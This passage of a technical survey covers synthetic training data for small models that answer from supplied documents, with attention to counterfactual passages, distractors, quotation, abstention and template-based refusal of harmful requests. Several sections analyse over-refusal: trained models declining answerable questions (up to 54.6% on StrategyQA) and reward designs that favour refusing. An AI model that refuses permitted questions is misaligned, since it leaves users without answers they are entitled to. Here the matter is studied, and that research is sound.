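| Irrelevant | The model's own answer without a passage, labelled "irrelevant context" |
| Empty | The model's own answer, labelled "empty context" |

A T5 model with 13 billion parameters proposed false answers, and a program substituted them into natural passages. In one altered passage, the officials who dissolved the Warsaw Pact meet in Russia instead of Hungary. The last two targets depend on what a particular model has already learned, so every model needs its own dataset.

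Li and colleagues tested T5 models of 3 and 13 billion parameters and PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion. With their training method, the largest model scored 24 times as high as with ordinary fine-tuning at following passages that contradicted its memory. For the 13-billion T5 model, removing the altered passages from the training data severely weakened this ability, while removing the irrelevant passages weakened its ability to ignore unhelpful text. These results suggest that the two abilities need separate training examples.

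Li and colleagues also found that ordinary question-answering data can teach a model to ignore its passage. Many such datasets pair a question with a retrieved passage that does not support the answer, so the model has to get the answer from somewhere else. After training on such data, the 13-billion-parameter T5 model followed 37% of contradicting passages. This rose to 54% with cleaner data, and to 69% when they also removed the noisiest dataset. None of these training sets contained altered passages. A correctly written template generator avoids the problem because its responses always match the sheets it prints.

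Training examples for an assistant restricted to product sheets should teach it to say when the sheet does not contain the answer. They should not copy KAFT's last two targets, which teach the model to answer from memory.

Swaps can teach the model falsehoods, but the effect appears small. When Li and colleagues asked the trained models the same questions without a passage, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the false answer 7.2% of the time, up from 6.1% before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 4.1% of the time, up from 3.3%. The attributed wording in the Lyon example may reduce the effect further.

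### What a rule-based swap gets wrong

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied entity swaps to natural questions without using a language model to write any text. Its program took 174,640 questions with passages, identified each answer's type, and drew a replacement from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. It produced 99,094 examples in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. Most of the rejected questions had answers that the software didn't recognise as named entities, such as descriptive phrases.

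The program rejected replacements that were much longer or shorter than the original, or that already appeared in the passage. A random sample of 200 examples then passed all four automatic checks, but those checks test the structure of an example, not whether it makes sense. One passage places a birth in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox, because the program replaced every "Chicago". In another of the three examples printed in the paper, the passage still contains "the Maldives", although the recorded answer is Sri Lanka. The checks could not have caught this error because the sample came only from the other of the two source datasets. The paper's stated contributions do not include a trained model, so the effect of such flaws on training is unknown.

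Building examples from a database is easier because the program already has the answer in a known field. When the program changes that answer, it must also change any fields that depend on it. If the atlas entry gives Lyon as the capital but still says the capital is on the Seine, the passage contradicts itself as well as the model's memory.

### Distractors beside the right passage

When there is only one sheet, the model can find the run time without checking the product's name. If a second sheet is added, the model needs the name to choose the right one.

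| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage | Product: Tarn 60. Run time on high: 14 hours. / Product: Tarn 40. Run time on high: 9 hours. |
| Question | How long does the Tarn 40 run on high? |
| Response | The Tarn 40 runs for 9 hours on high. |

The distractor needs its own value for the same attribute. If the Tarn 60 sheet listed no run time, the model could answer correctly by finding the only run time in the passage.

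*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) distinguishes easy distractors (one filler sentence repeated), random ones (unrelated Wikipedia passages) and hard ones (passages on the same topic that lack the answer). For a question about a lantern, a sheet for a similar lantern is a hard distractor, and a sheet for a kettle is closer to a random one. Hard distractors are more useful for training because search engines mostly return related documents.

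Even a few distractors can lower a model's score. In *NanoKnow* (2026), when the right passage was furthest from the question, the small open model nanochat scored 0.447 with one distractor and 0.378 with four.

A fixed layout in the training examples can also mislead a model. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found in early tests that a model trained on a fixed number of passages lost the ability to handle fewer, and might even invent the missing ones. The right passage often came first, so the model paid too much attention to that position. The researchers fixed both problems by dropping a random number of passages and shuffling the order in half the examples. A template generator can do both in a few lines of code.

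Some examples should contain no distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) proposes a training set in which questions come with distractors, hints, both or neither. For product sheets, a builder could similarly vary the number of distractors from zero to four. Removing the correct sheet and leaving the distractors turns the record into an example where the model should abstain.

### Responses that quote their source

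A response can include the line it relies on:

> The sheet for the Tarn 40 gives "Run time on high: 9 hours", so it runs for 9 hours on high.

The generator selects the line that each answer comes from, so it can add the quotation automatically. When the model is in use, a simple text search can confirm that the quoted words are in the sheet, but not that they support the answer. For example, a model asked how long a product runs could accurately quote "Warranty: 2 years", which doesn't answer the question.

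In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained models to ignore unhelpful documents, called distractors, and quote the relevant passage word for word while working out the answer. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes how to build similar records from existing datasets. A program places four distractors beside the right document, taking them from other questions where necessary. GPT-3.5 then writes a chain of reasoning that cites the right document and ends with the answer.

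The lantern example puts the quotation before the answer because the order probably matters. A language model writes from left to right, so a quotation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify an answer already written.

### CANOE: 10,000 questions from a database of facts

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANOE, a training method that combines synthetic questions with reinforcement learning. The questions come from facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has three parts, such as a game, the relation "country of origin" and a country. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each fact, with the third part as the answer, so the data combines database facts with model-written text.

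The training set has 10,000 items. In 2,000, the passage states the answer directly, and 2,000 more require the model to combine up to four facts. Another 1,000 mix passages from up to three questions. The other 5,000 are altered versions of these kinds, with a false but plausible answer written into the passage.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes seven responses to each question. Each response contains reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. A program gives one point if the short answer matches the recorded one and one point for correct formatting. It then gives the model the question again, with the long answer in place of the passage, and awards a third point if the model produces the correct short answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

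They also used the same 10,000 items for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the table below, the first two columns give the percentage of responses that contain the right answer. The last column also includes scores for how faithfully the models summarise, simplify and explain texts.

| Model | Training | Altered passages (ConFiQA) | Retrieved passages (FollowRAG) | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
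| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 58.2 | 44.8 | 57.4 |
| | Supervised | 70.3 | 21.0 | 56.4 |
| | Reinforcement | 80.9 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | None | 61.0 | 45.3 | 60.2 |
| | Supervised | 69.8 | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| | Reinforcement | 75.2 | 50.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | None | 47.3 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| | Reinforcement | 87.4 | 54.6 | 77.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning on template-generated examples, both models improved on altered passages, which resembled their training data, but got worse on passages from a real search system. Llama's score on the search passages fell by more than half. The drop may be partly because the training passages always contained the answer, whereas retrieved passages often don't.

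Reinforcement learning raised Llama's headline score by 22.6 points, but this stricter score requires an exact match on most of the question-answering tasks. On one set of true passages, Llama's exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 59.3% to 84.9%. Much of the headline gain therefore comes from learning to answer briefly. The average gain of 16.2 points on the looser score is a better estimate of how much Llama's reading improved.

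When Si and colleagues replaced the altered passages with true ones, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short answers fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. It fell to 69.4% when they instead used plain items in place of those that combine several facts. They also found little benefit from training this model on more than 10,000 items.

Rewarding only the short answer led the model to copy fragments of the passage whatever the task. When asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". Template data has the same weakness if every response is a copied value, so it needs some responses in full sentences and some tasks other than lookup.

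The training set has no category of unanswerable questions, and one of the paper's examples suggests a drawback. When asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replied that the passages did not mention it. The trained model found a sitcom episode in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be the Greek custom. Si and colleagues count that as an improvement, but an operator who wanted strict grounding might prefer the original model's answer.

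### Pleias-RAG: quotation in very small models

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, to answer from supplied sources and quote them. They used about 3.1 million examples, totaling about 9.5 billion tokens. This training is closer to a second round of pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning.

The passages are real excerpts from administrative records, old books, scientific papers and websites. For each example, a 12-billion-parameter model wrote a question answerable from a randomly chosen excerpt, and a keyword search found other excerpts to go with it. Another version of that model wrote the reasoning and the answer, with literal quotations inside reference tags. The data is therefore largely model-written, but rules dropped and shuffled passages and gave about 5% of the examples an unrelated question to teach refusal.

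The Pleias models beat other models below 4 billion parameters on two tests that require combining facts from several passages, and were competitive with some of 7 to 8 billion. The 350-million-parameter model at least partly answered 407 of the 864 questions that two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both failed. The judge was a model from the same family as the one that generated the training data, which may have favoured the Pleias models. Langlais and colleagues point out that the unhelpful passages in these tests are often completely unrelated to the question, which makes them easier to dismiss than those in real use.

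In one example of what the models learned, a model is asked for a tax office's opening hours. It copies the relevant sentence from the third source and then quotes the same sentence as its reference.

The model still has trouble when the sources lack the answer. When asked for the name of Magnus Carlsen's wife, with sources that discuss the chess player but not his marriage, it gives a general biography. The 5% of examples meant to teach refusal had questions completely unrelated to the sources, so they gave the model little practice with sources that cover the subject but not the answer.

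### Two models with 125 million parameters

Two individuals have published models at the bottom of the size range, each with a short description (a model card). Both models come from single, unreviewed runs, so they are useful as case studies but not as firm evidence. The training questions and answers were written by a version of Google's Gemini, not generated from templates, and covered passages from legal and financial documents, among other text.

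The first card, *slm125m-live-sft · cautious*, compares two versions of one model. The "eager" version trained on 15,000 synthetic pairs. The "cautious" version also trained on 40,000 human-written examples from the SQuAD v2 dataset, including 13,351 unanswerable questions.

| Measure | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable questions | 15.1% | 80.7% |
| Refuses answerable questions | 17.2% | 55.1% |
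| Exact-match score on SQuAD v2 | 7.4 | 49.1 |
| Unsupported answers on held-out legal and financial passages | 62.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the rise in the exact-match score comes from refusals. About 49% of the test questions are unanswerable, and SQuAD v2 counts a refusal as correct on those, so a model that refused everything would score about 49. By the same arithmetic, refusals account for about 40 of the cautious model's 49.1 points and nearly all of the eager model's 7.4.

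The cautious model learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions to some extent, at least on questions from the dataset it trained on. It refused unanswerable questions about 26 points more often than answerable ones, while the eager model refused answerable ones a little more often. The author's conclusion that the human data taught the model to decline and not to read is therefore slightly too harsh. On legal and financial passages, however, the answers the cautious model did give were no more reliable than before.

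The second card, narendraalluri's *slm-125m-sft*, describes a model trained on 11,563 synthetic records, of which 10% were refusals, at a cost of $0.22. A filter removed any record whose answer contained a number that wasn't in the passage. The model refused 67.2% of unanswerable questions and 12.0% of answerable ones. The test had only 58 unanswerable questions, so the 67.2% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The questions also differ from those on the first card, so the second model's better balance of refusals doesn't show that its recipe is better.

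In 92.6% of its numerical answers, the second model used only figures found in the passage. But it also described "a decrease of 6%" where the passage reported an increase. A filter that checks only whether the numbers appear in the passage would miss this kind of mistake.

### Lookup and inference

These results suggest that training can teach a small model to find a value, copy it and present it with a citation. However, the direct evidence comes from hybrid or model-written data, so it is uncertain how well purely template-generated data would work.

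Inferring an answer from ordinary prose is harder. A customer review might mention that someone switched on the Tarn 40 at nine in the evening and that it went out at six. The answer is still 9 hours, but that figure doesn't appear in the review. A builder could write a template for that sentence, but the model might learn to subtract the times only in that wording. Training for this kind of question needs passages that describe the same fact in many ways.

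The base model also matters. After training on the same CANOE data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored nearly five points higher on average than the 7-billion one. According to the first model card, its model reads poorly because it is small. That may be right, but the card includes no larger model trained on the same data, and Pleias-RAG-350M does much better at less than three times the size. Pleias-RAG-350M was trained on about 200 times as many synthetic examples, drawn from far more varied text. Someone with a few thousand template records and a 125-million-parameter model should probably keep the sheets in a fixed format and limit the questions to what is written on them.

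## Making examples that teach a model to decline when the answer is missing

An answer can be missing from the supplied text, from what the model learned in training, or from both. The generator writes the text, so it can produce any number of examples in which the text lacks the answer. It has no record of what the model learned, so making examples of missing knowledge requires either testing the particular model or using questions that no model could answer.

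### Deletion, replacement and near misses

A builder can make a question about the Tarn 40 unanswerable by deleting the line of its sheet that contains the answer, by supplying only other products' sheets, or by leaving the sheet unchanged and asking for a similar detail that it doesn't give.

| Construction | Passage | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The Tarn 40 sheet without its run time | How long does the Tarn 40 run on high? | The product sheet does not give the run time of the Tarn 40 on high. |
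| Replacement | Sheets for the Tarn 25 and the Tarn 60 | How long does the Tarn 40 run on high? | These sheets do not cover the Tarn 40. |
| Near miss | The complete Tarn 40 sheet | How long does the Tarn 40 run on low? | The product sheet gives a run time on high, 9 hours, but none on low. |

Deleting the answer changes the least, so it gives the cleanest minimal pair. Replacing the document is closer to what happens when a search system doesn't have the right one. A near miss is probably the hardest for the model because the sheet contains a tempting wrong answer, such as 9 hours, which is a run time for the right product but not the one the question asks for. The small Pleias model failed on a near miss when asked about Magnus Carlsen's wife.

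A program can write near misses by changing one qualifier or one digit of a product name, then checking that the sheet has no line for the result. Some sheets should list a run time on low, or the model will learn to treat the word "low" as a signal to decline. But the program can only make the near misses on its lists. A customer might ask how long the lantern runs on high in freezing weather, or after three years of use, and the program will cover those questions only if somebody thought of them. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) describes the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 dataset behind the "cautious" 125-million-parameter model, as adversarially constructed, a method that takes more work.

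### Choosing what to delete

Deleting a line makes a question unanswerable only if nothing else in the passage supplies the same information. Majmudar and Filatova measured this in 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. For every example sentence $j$ they computed a Question Damage Score:

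$$D_Q(j) = \text{the number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word, so deleting the example damages both. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, there was at least one example whose deletion damaged a question. The other seven had enough repetition that no single deletion damaged any question. Someone who builds training data by deleting sentences at random will therefore label some answerable questions as unanswerable.

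The score is only approximate for natural language because it treats each word as a unit, while a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. When the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash check the 46 damaged puzzles, it labeled 13 as still solvable.

For a product sheet, the program can calculate the score exactly if it records which lines can answer which questions. A search for the deleted value finds a second mention of it, but misses an answer that has to be calculated. If the sheet gives the battery's energy as 16 watt-hours and the lamp's power on high as 1.8 watts, a customer can still calculate the deleted run time, about 9 hours. TreeCut, a 2025 set of generated arithmetic problems that Majmudar and Filatova discuss, avoids this by building each problem from a tree of quantities and relations. Its generator removes a link on the only path to the answer,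 so it can prove that the problem has no solution. A sheet generator could store the same kind of tree.

Majmudar and Filatova used their pairs for testing, not training. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all large commercial models, 106 puzzles with one example deleted, and told them to write "N/A" where the context was insufficient. GPT abstained on none of the puzzles it had answered before the deletion, Gemini on two and Claude on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions and deletions chosen to do damage, so they didn't depend on whether the missing example mattered.

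Some scores went up. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion of an example it had labeled essential. The models may have seen the published puzzles in training, or inferred the missing forms from general knowledge of languages. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so chance could explain some of the gains. Deleting information from published text may leave a question the model can still answer, which is another reason to invent the products.

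### Replacing the passages: a full experiment

Replacement is easy to automate with natural questions, because a search engine can supply the wrong passages. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) started from BeerQA, a dataset whose questions need evidence from several Wikipedia passages. They ranked passages with BM25, a standard formula based on the words a passage shares with the question. To make a question unanswerable, they replaced all the right passages with high-ranking wrong ones and set the correct response to the fixed string "NO-RES". This method edits natural-question examples and uses no templates. Its labels are less certain than those of a generated product sheet, since a passage that nobody marked as evidence may still contain the answer.

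Small models needed the training to refuse reliably. When the prompt told them to refuse if the passages did not support an answer, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) refused 74.9% of unanswerable questions, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) 62.7%, Gemma 2 (2 billion) 57.8%, and a DeepSeek-R1 model (7 billion) 52.0%.

Rajapakse and de Rijke then trained the Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the model. The score for a whole response was

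$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{align}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ adds points for the right answer, or for "NO-RES" when the question is unanswerable, and subtracts the same number for anything else. The number grows from 3 to 7 during training. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is plus or minus 1 for using the required tags, and $R_{\text{align}}$ comes from a separate model that judges general quality. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The new part is the relevance reward:

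$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d} \text{Rel}(q, d)$$

A ranking model scores how relevant the response's reasoning $r$ and each passage are to the question $q$. The reward is the reasoning's score minus the score of the most relevant passage $d$, so it is positive only when the reasoning is more relevant than every passage. This should favour reasoning that combines several passages. Rajapakse and de Rijke call the full method RSRR.

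The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Measure | Before training | PPO without the relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals when the evidence is missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong refusals with only the right passages | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong refusals with distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers with only the right passages | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
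| Correct answers with distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

Refusals became much more common everywhere, including on questions the model should have answered. The share of correct answers also rose. Of the answerable questions that the model did not refuse, it got about half right before RSRR and about three quarters right after. Some of this improvement comes from better formatting, because an answer outside the tags counted as wrong. The paper's abstract gives the relative gain in robustness to distractors as 39.8%, but the averages in the paper rise from 40.0% to 53.5%, which is a relative gain of about 34%.

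The correctness reward may itself encourage over-refusal. It penalises a wrong answer and a wrong refusal equally, but refusing is always right on an unanswerable question, while attempting an answer is only sometimes right on an answerable one. Let $p$ be the chance that the passages are sufficient and $a$ the chance that the model answers correctly when they are. Answering earns more than refusing only if

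$$p > \frac{1}{1 + a}$$

A model that gets 60% of answerable questions right should therefore refuse unless it estimates at least a 62.5% chance that the documents contain the evidence. The relevance reward presumably discourages refusal, since a statement that the documents lack the answer is unlikely to be more relevant than the documents. That would explain why RSRR refuses less than plain PPO on both kinds of question.

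### Why StrategyQA suffered most

Most of the added wrong refusals came from one dataset. These are the rates with only the right passages supplied:

| Dataset | Form of the answers | Before training | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA (used for training) | A phrase | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| BioASQ | Yes, no or a phrase | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 9.2% | 54.6% |

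StrategyQA accounts for about three fifths of the rise in the average, although it has only 229 test questions and BeerQA has 14,121. StrategyQA's questions depend on steps that no passage spells out. One example, from the title of the paper that introduced it, is whether Aristotle used a laptop. One passage might give Aristotle's dates and another the history of the laptop, but neither would state that he didn't use one. Rajapakse and de Rijke suggest that the trained model treats such evidence as insufficient and declines.

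The table suggests a related explanation. In BeerQA the answer is usually a phrase that appears in the right passages and is missing when those passages are replaced. A model can learn to look for a suitable phrase and decline if it finds none, which works on BeerQA but fails wherever the answer is "yes". Wrong refusals do increase as the answers become harder to copy, but with four datasets, one of them used for training, this is only a suggestion. Acting on it takes little effort, so a product-sheet generator should include plenty of answerable questions such as "Will the Tarn 40 last a ten-hour night?", where the response is not simply a value from the sheet.

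The paper reports that, with distractors added, the RSRR model wrongly refused 85.6% of the StrategyQA questions and got 34.5% right, which totals more than 100%. The accuracy figures average over three prompts, so perhaps the refusal figures come from only one of them.

### When the model could have answered from memory

Rajapakse and de Rijke count a refusal as correct whenever the passages lack the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* counts the same refusal as a mistake if the model can answer the question from memory, even when every supplied passage is irrelevant.

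That study compared ways of training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on natural questions. One, from *R-Tuning*, attaches refusals to questions the model gets wrong. Another added irrelevant passages to each training prompt and used the true answer as the target if the model could already give it, and a refusal if it couldn't. In the tests, the model received ten passages.

| Training | All ten irrelevant: refused | All ten irrelevant: refused among questions it could answer from memory | One passage has the answer: refused |
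|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| *R-Tuning* | 71.7% | 67.8% | 7.0% |
| Irrelevant passages in the prompts | 42.3% | 27.0% | 23.0% |

The researchers conclude that *R-Tuning* makes over-refusal worse and that training with irrelevant passages reduces it. This is right for an assistant that may fall back on its own knowledge. An assistant that must answer only from the sheet should ideally score 100% in the first column and zero in the last, and *R-Tuning* comes closest of the trained models. A builder therefore has to decide whether the assistant may use its own knowledge before interpreting a published refusal rate or judging which of two methods is better.

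The table also shows that a model taught to refuse using only irrelevant passages wrongly declined nearly a quarter of the questions for which it had been given the answer. Adding training examples with useful passages, always followed by an answer, eliminated those refusals. It also cut refusals from 42.3% to 6.0% when every passage was irrelevant.

### Probing the model before choosing the response

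If the operator does want the model to use its own knowledge, most of the data can still be generated from templates. For example, a program could fill "Who directed {film}?" from a database, put each question to the model, and compare the reply with the recorded director. The target is the director's name if they match and "I don't know who directed {film}." if they don't. The answers in the database must be real for this to work.

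*R-Tuning* used this split in 2023, with one attempt per question. In its main version, the target always contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A second version asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers score 0, and an even split between two answers scores about 0.69. The program labelled the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure". This needs no answer key, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times counts as certain. The fixed half is also arbitrary, since a weak model may know much less than half of the answers.

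A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 95.7% of questions about concepts that do not exist, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

The evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects is weaker for small models. The researchers ranked each model's answers by its confidence and measured how consistently the correct ones came first, on a scale to 100. These are the results on subjects left out of training:

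| Model size | ParaRel: ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel: *R-Tuning* | MMLU: ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU: *R-Tuning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| 13 billion | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Only the 13-billion-parameter model improved clearly on both. At 3 and 7 billion, the method helped in two cases and hurt in two.

### Two conflicts in the labels

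Sorting training questions by whether the model answers them correctly can teach it to decline questions it could answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that accuracy on a trivia dataset fell from 45.1% to 28.6% after such training. They attribute the drop to two kinds of conflict between the labels and the model.

A static conflict arises when the model represents two questions almost identically but their training targets differ. For example, a model might guess the director of one obscure film correctly and another wrongly, so the target is an answer for the first question and a refusal for the second, despite their similar representations. Template questions are probably especially prone to this because they share every word except those filled into the template.

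A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels reflect what it could answer beforehand. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions it already answered confidently, then tested it again. Among multiple-choice questions where the correct option had started with a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. Many of these questions would still have "I don't know" as their target answer in the full training run. On open trivia questions, only 12% to 23% improved, depending on how many examples the brief training used, but this measure was coarser because it counted correct answers out of ten attempts.

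Their method, CRaFT, uses the brief training run to decide which examples to keep:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question, before and after the brief run.
2. Keep questions with high correctness as candidates for answers.
3. Keep questions with low correctness as candidates for refusals only if correctness fell during the brief run, and discard the rest.
4. From the answer candidates, take those on which the model was most certain. From the refusal candidates, take those on which it was least certain.
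5. Give the refusal examples "I don't know" as their target, and train the original model on the combined set.

Here are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from the datasets used in training:

| Training | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
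| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but it gave fewer correct answers than the simpler method here, and in seven of their eight comparisons overall. What it reduced was wrong answers. It comes out ahead on the score that they designed, which works out as

$$\text{THS} = c - w \cdot \frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

where $c$ and $w$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ the shares before. On MMLU the original model gave about two correct answers for every wrong one, so each wrong answer cancels two correct ones, and CRaFT leads by 34.0 to 20.4. If a wrong answer cancelled only one, the lead would shrink to 43.7 against 42.3. Whether CRaFT is worth the extra training run depends on how much the operator minds a wrong answer.

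Both methods also trained on four refusals for every ordinary answer. That ratio could cause plenty of over-refusal by itself, even with perfect labels.

Training a model on questions it can't answer may affect how it answers questions on other subjects. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues titled "Unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate". If that is true, pairing unfamiliar questions with confident answers teaches a model to guess, whatever the questions are about. This would be a reason for caution with the main version of *R-Tuning*, whose targets give an answer the model doesn't know before adding "I am unsure".

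### Terms that no model has seen

A builder can avoid probing by asking about things that don't exist. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) did this on a large scale in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, with a dataset called HypoTermInstruct. They took 909 invented terms from an earlier benchmark and searched for each, including spelling and word-order variants, in three search engines and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. More than a quarter of the terms turned up in these searches, leaving 676, so a builder who makes up product names should search for them too.

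A language model with 405 billion parameters wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one, such as how negative publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". Three large models then wrote responses that explain publicity and state that the model has no information about the flux. After automatic checks, the dataset had 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions. The data is hybrid because a program controls which terms exist and language models write the text. The researchers also had questions in which a program had replaced the invented term with a real one, but left these out of training because the swaps could produce bad grammar or nonsense.

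Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel mixed one response to each of 8,961 questions with general instruction data to make a training set of 68,856 examples. A control set of the same size had only general data. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. They used 100 combinations of training settings for each version and each dataset, making 800 runs in 400 matched pairs. None of the terms in the test appeared in training.

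The table gives the median difference between matched runs. FactScore checks individual facts in longer texts such as biographies, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Invented terms | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | +0.19% | +0.39% | −0.26% | −1.87% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15% | +0.86% | −0.26% | −0.58% |
| Gemma 4B, base | +24.95% | +0.69% | −0.35% | −2.29% |
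| Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91% | +0.61% | −0.31% | −0.46% |

The paper reports a median gain on invented terms of 26.5% for Gemma and 2.2% for Llama. Each figure covers 100 settings, so an unlucky choice of learning rate can't explain the gap, but two models are too few to identify the cause.

The drawbacks were mostly small. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for the base versions. The researchers suggest that the data teaches a model to help whenever it is confident, and a model is usually confident about harmful subjects. On questions about real terms, explicit refusals rose by 0.10% to 1.84%, but responses that ignored the terms altogether fell by more, so the models gave useful responses slightly more often than the controls.

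### Does recognising an invented word amount to knowing one's limits?

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that their models learned to detect missing knowledge in general. But some of their test terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", look made up, so the models could have learned only to decline questions that contain odd strings of words. This would not help with an ordinary question about a real but obscure film.

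The researchers' best evidence comes from FactScore, whose prompts contain no invented terms. Asked for a biography of the singer Liam Payne, a control model invented a film career for him. The matching HypoTermInstruct model also called him an actor but did not invent any films. The researchers chose this pair because it had the largest difference in score, so it shows the effect at its strongest. The median improvement was under 1% for every model, but it was consistent enough across the runs to be statistically significant, so the training does carry over slightly to prompts without invented terms.

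The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with linear probes, simple classifiers that find a direction separating two kinds of input. Probes distinguished real terms from invented ones more accurately after training. The direction that separated these terms was nearly at right angles to the one separating easy questions from hard ones, with an average cosine within 0.02 of zero. The researchers take this to mean that a model can learn humility without losing knowledge.

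The result is weaker than it sounds, because Llama's internal activity at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If anything, the result is evidence against a general sense of limits. If the model recognised invented terms by noticing its own ignorance, we might expect it to use some of the same signal for questions that are too hard for it, but the probes found almost no overlap.

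A product assistant may need only a narrower habit. Customers will ask about models that the company never made, and a generator can produce thousands of these questions. The response should follow the wording of HypoTermInstruct's example and say that the assistant has no information about the product. "There is no Tarn 45" would deny the premise, and it would become false if the company later released a Tarn 45.

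## Making examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests

Harmful and harmless requests should share templates, just as questions about stated and missing facts do. If every harmful request in the training data asks for a message and every harmless one asks about a lantern, a model may refuse to write harmless messages and comply with harmful requests that look like product questions.

### Sharing templates and fills

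Here is the template "Write a message asking my grandmother for {item}" with two fills.

| Fill | Response |
|---|---|
| her soup recipe | Hi Grandma, could you send me your soup recipe? I'd love to make it this weekend. |
| her bank password | I can't help you get someone else's bank password. If she wants help with her account, her bank can explain how to give you access. |

In this minimal pair, only the fill can decide the response. The harmless request is known as a benign twin.

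The model could still learn to refuse whenever a request mentions a bank password. A second template prevents this by putting the same fill in a harmless request.

| Template | her soup recipe | her bank password |
|---|---|---|
| Write a message asking my grandmother for {item}. | Write it | Refuse |
| Write a message reminding my grandmother never to share {item}. | Write it | Write it |

The correct response now depends on both the template and the fill, so a person has to label each combination, not just each template. Ten templates and 20 fills make 200 combinations, which one person can read in an afternoon.

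Each template also needs roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless fills. If a template appears with nine harmful fills and one harmless one, a model that refuses whenever it sees the template will be right nine times out of ten.

### How MSafeTemp makes its requests

MSafeTemp applies the idea of benign twins on a much larger scale. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built it to train and test models in many languages. They used templates partly because a safety-trained model is likely to refuse to translate a harmful request. A template leaves out the harmful phrase, so the rest of the sentence is harmless and the model will translate it.

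The training data starts from 2,500 harmful English requests, called seeds, from an existing dataset named WildGuardMix. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, then does the writing:

1. It replaces the short phrases that make a request harmful with typed slots.
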